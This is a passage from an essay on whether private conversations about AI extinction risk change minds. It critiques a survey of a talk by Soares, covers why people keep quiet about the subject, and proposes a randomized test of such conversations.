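| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
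| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

This is encouraging for anyone who plans to talk to a friend who has barely considered the subject, though 60 percent of 15 people is only nine. The survey also measured familiarity only after the event, so some people may have said they had known little because the talk surprised them.

The audience was unusual, since people chose to attend a talk about a book with that title, and 93 percent of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of US voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no control group, so the results can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of spending an hour thinking about extinction. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the reported average change is too high. People may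 also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares, who argued for one side on stage, also co-wrote the study.

A private conversation could be more or less persuasive than Soares was. He argues about AI for a living and had an audience that came to listen. The nurse has no such practice, and her sister may want to talk about something else, but her sister has known and trusted her for decades. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask whether anyone planned to raise the subject with other people, so their results don't test the later steps in Wiblin's argument.

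### What keeps people quiet

Someone who says at dinner that AI might kill everyone risks sounding paranoid. Even experts get an awkward reception. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, posted that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10 percent, many people treated it as either a public relations blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Nobody would suspect a friend or relative with no stake in an AI company of marketing. That person could also mention that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, which might make their own worry seem less strange.

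People may also stay quiet because they don't understand AI well. This should matter less with a friend than with a legislator, because it is easier to admit ignorance to a friend. The sister might still ask how a chatbot could kill anyone. Wiblin suggests sending people a video, so the nurse wouldn't have to answer. He also recommends telling people how one's own thinking has changed, which takes no technical knowledge.

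The fear of upsetting people is harder to dismiss. Trippenbach and colleagues list not wanting to think about death as one reason people don't engage with warnings of extinction. A friend who has just had a baby may not want to hear such a warning, and according to Witte's theory, a frightened listener who sees nothing to do may start avoiding the subject. They might also avoid the person who keeps raising it. In Roniger's Oxford experiment, even people who read the article that covered only dangers became slightly more willing to start a conversation. That is somewhat reassuring, but the experiment didn't test how their listeners would feel.

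For people who are already worried, Wiblin also advises suggesting specific ways to help. Bandura thought people gain confidence by watching others, so telling a worried friend "I wrote to my representative last week, and it took ten minutes" may help more than giving them another estimate of the risk. It also gives the friend a way to reach someone in power, who wouldn't otherwise hear about the conversation.

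### Measuring a private conversation

No study seems to have measured what happens after someone raises AI risk with a friend or relative. The closest evidence comes from interviews with 97 AI researchers in early 2022. In a follow-up five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15 percent said it had led them to do anything new in their work. These were experts talking to an interviewer, the changes were self-reported, and there was no comparison group. Still, the gap between the two figures is a reason not to assume that a friend who agrees will act.

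A campaign could run a better test with a few hundred volunteers. Each would name two friends and toss a coin to decide which of them to talk to about AI risk that month. Three months later, a polling firm would ask both friends, without mentioning the volunteer, which national issues mattered most to them, whether they had contacted a legislator about AI, and whether they had raised the subject with anyone else. If the two friends know each other, they might discuss what the volunteer said, which would make the conversations look less effective than they were. But answers to the last question would give the first real estimate of how often people who hear about AI risk from a friend raise it with others.
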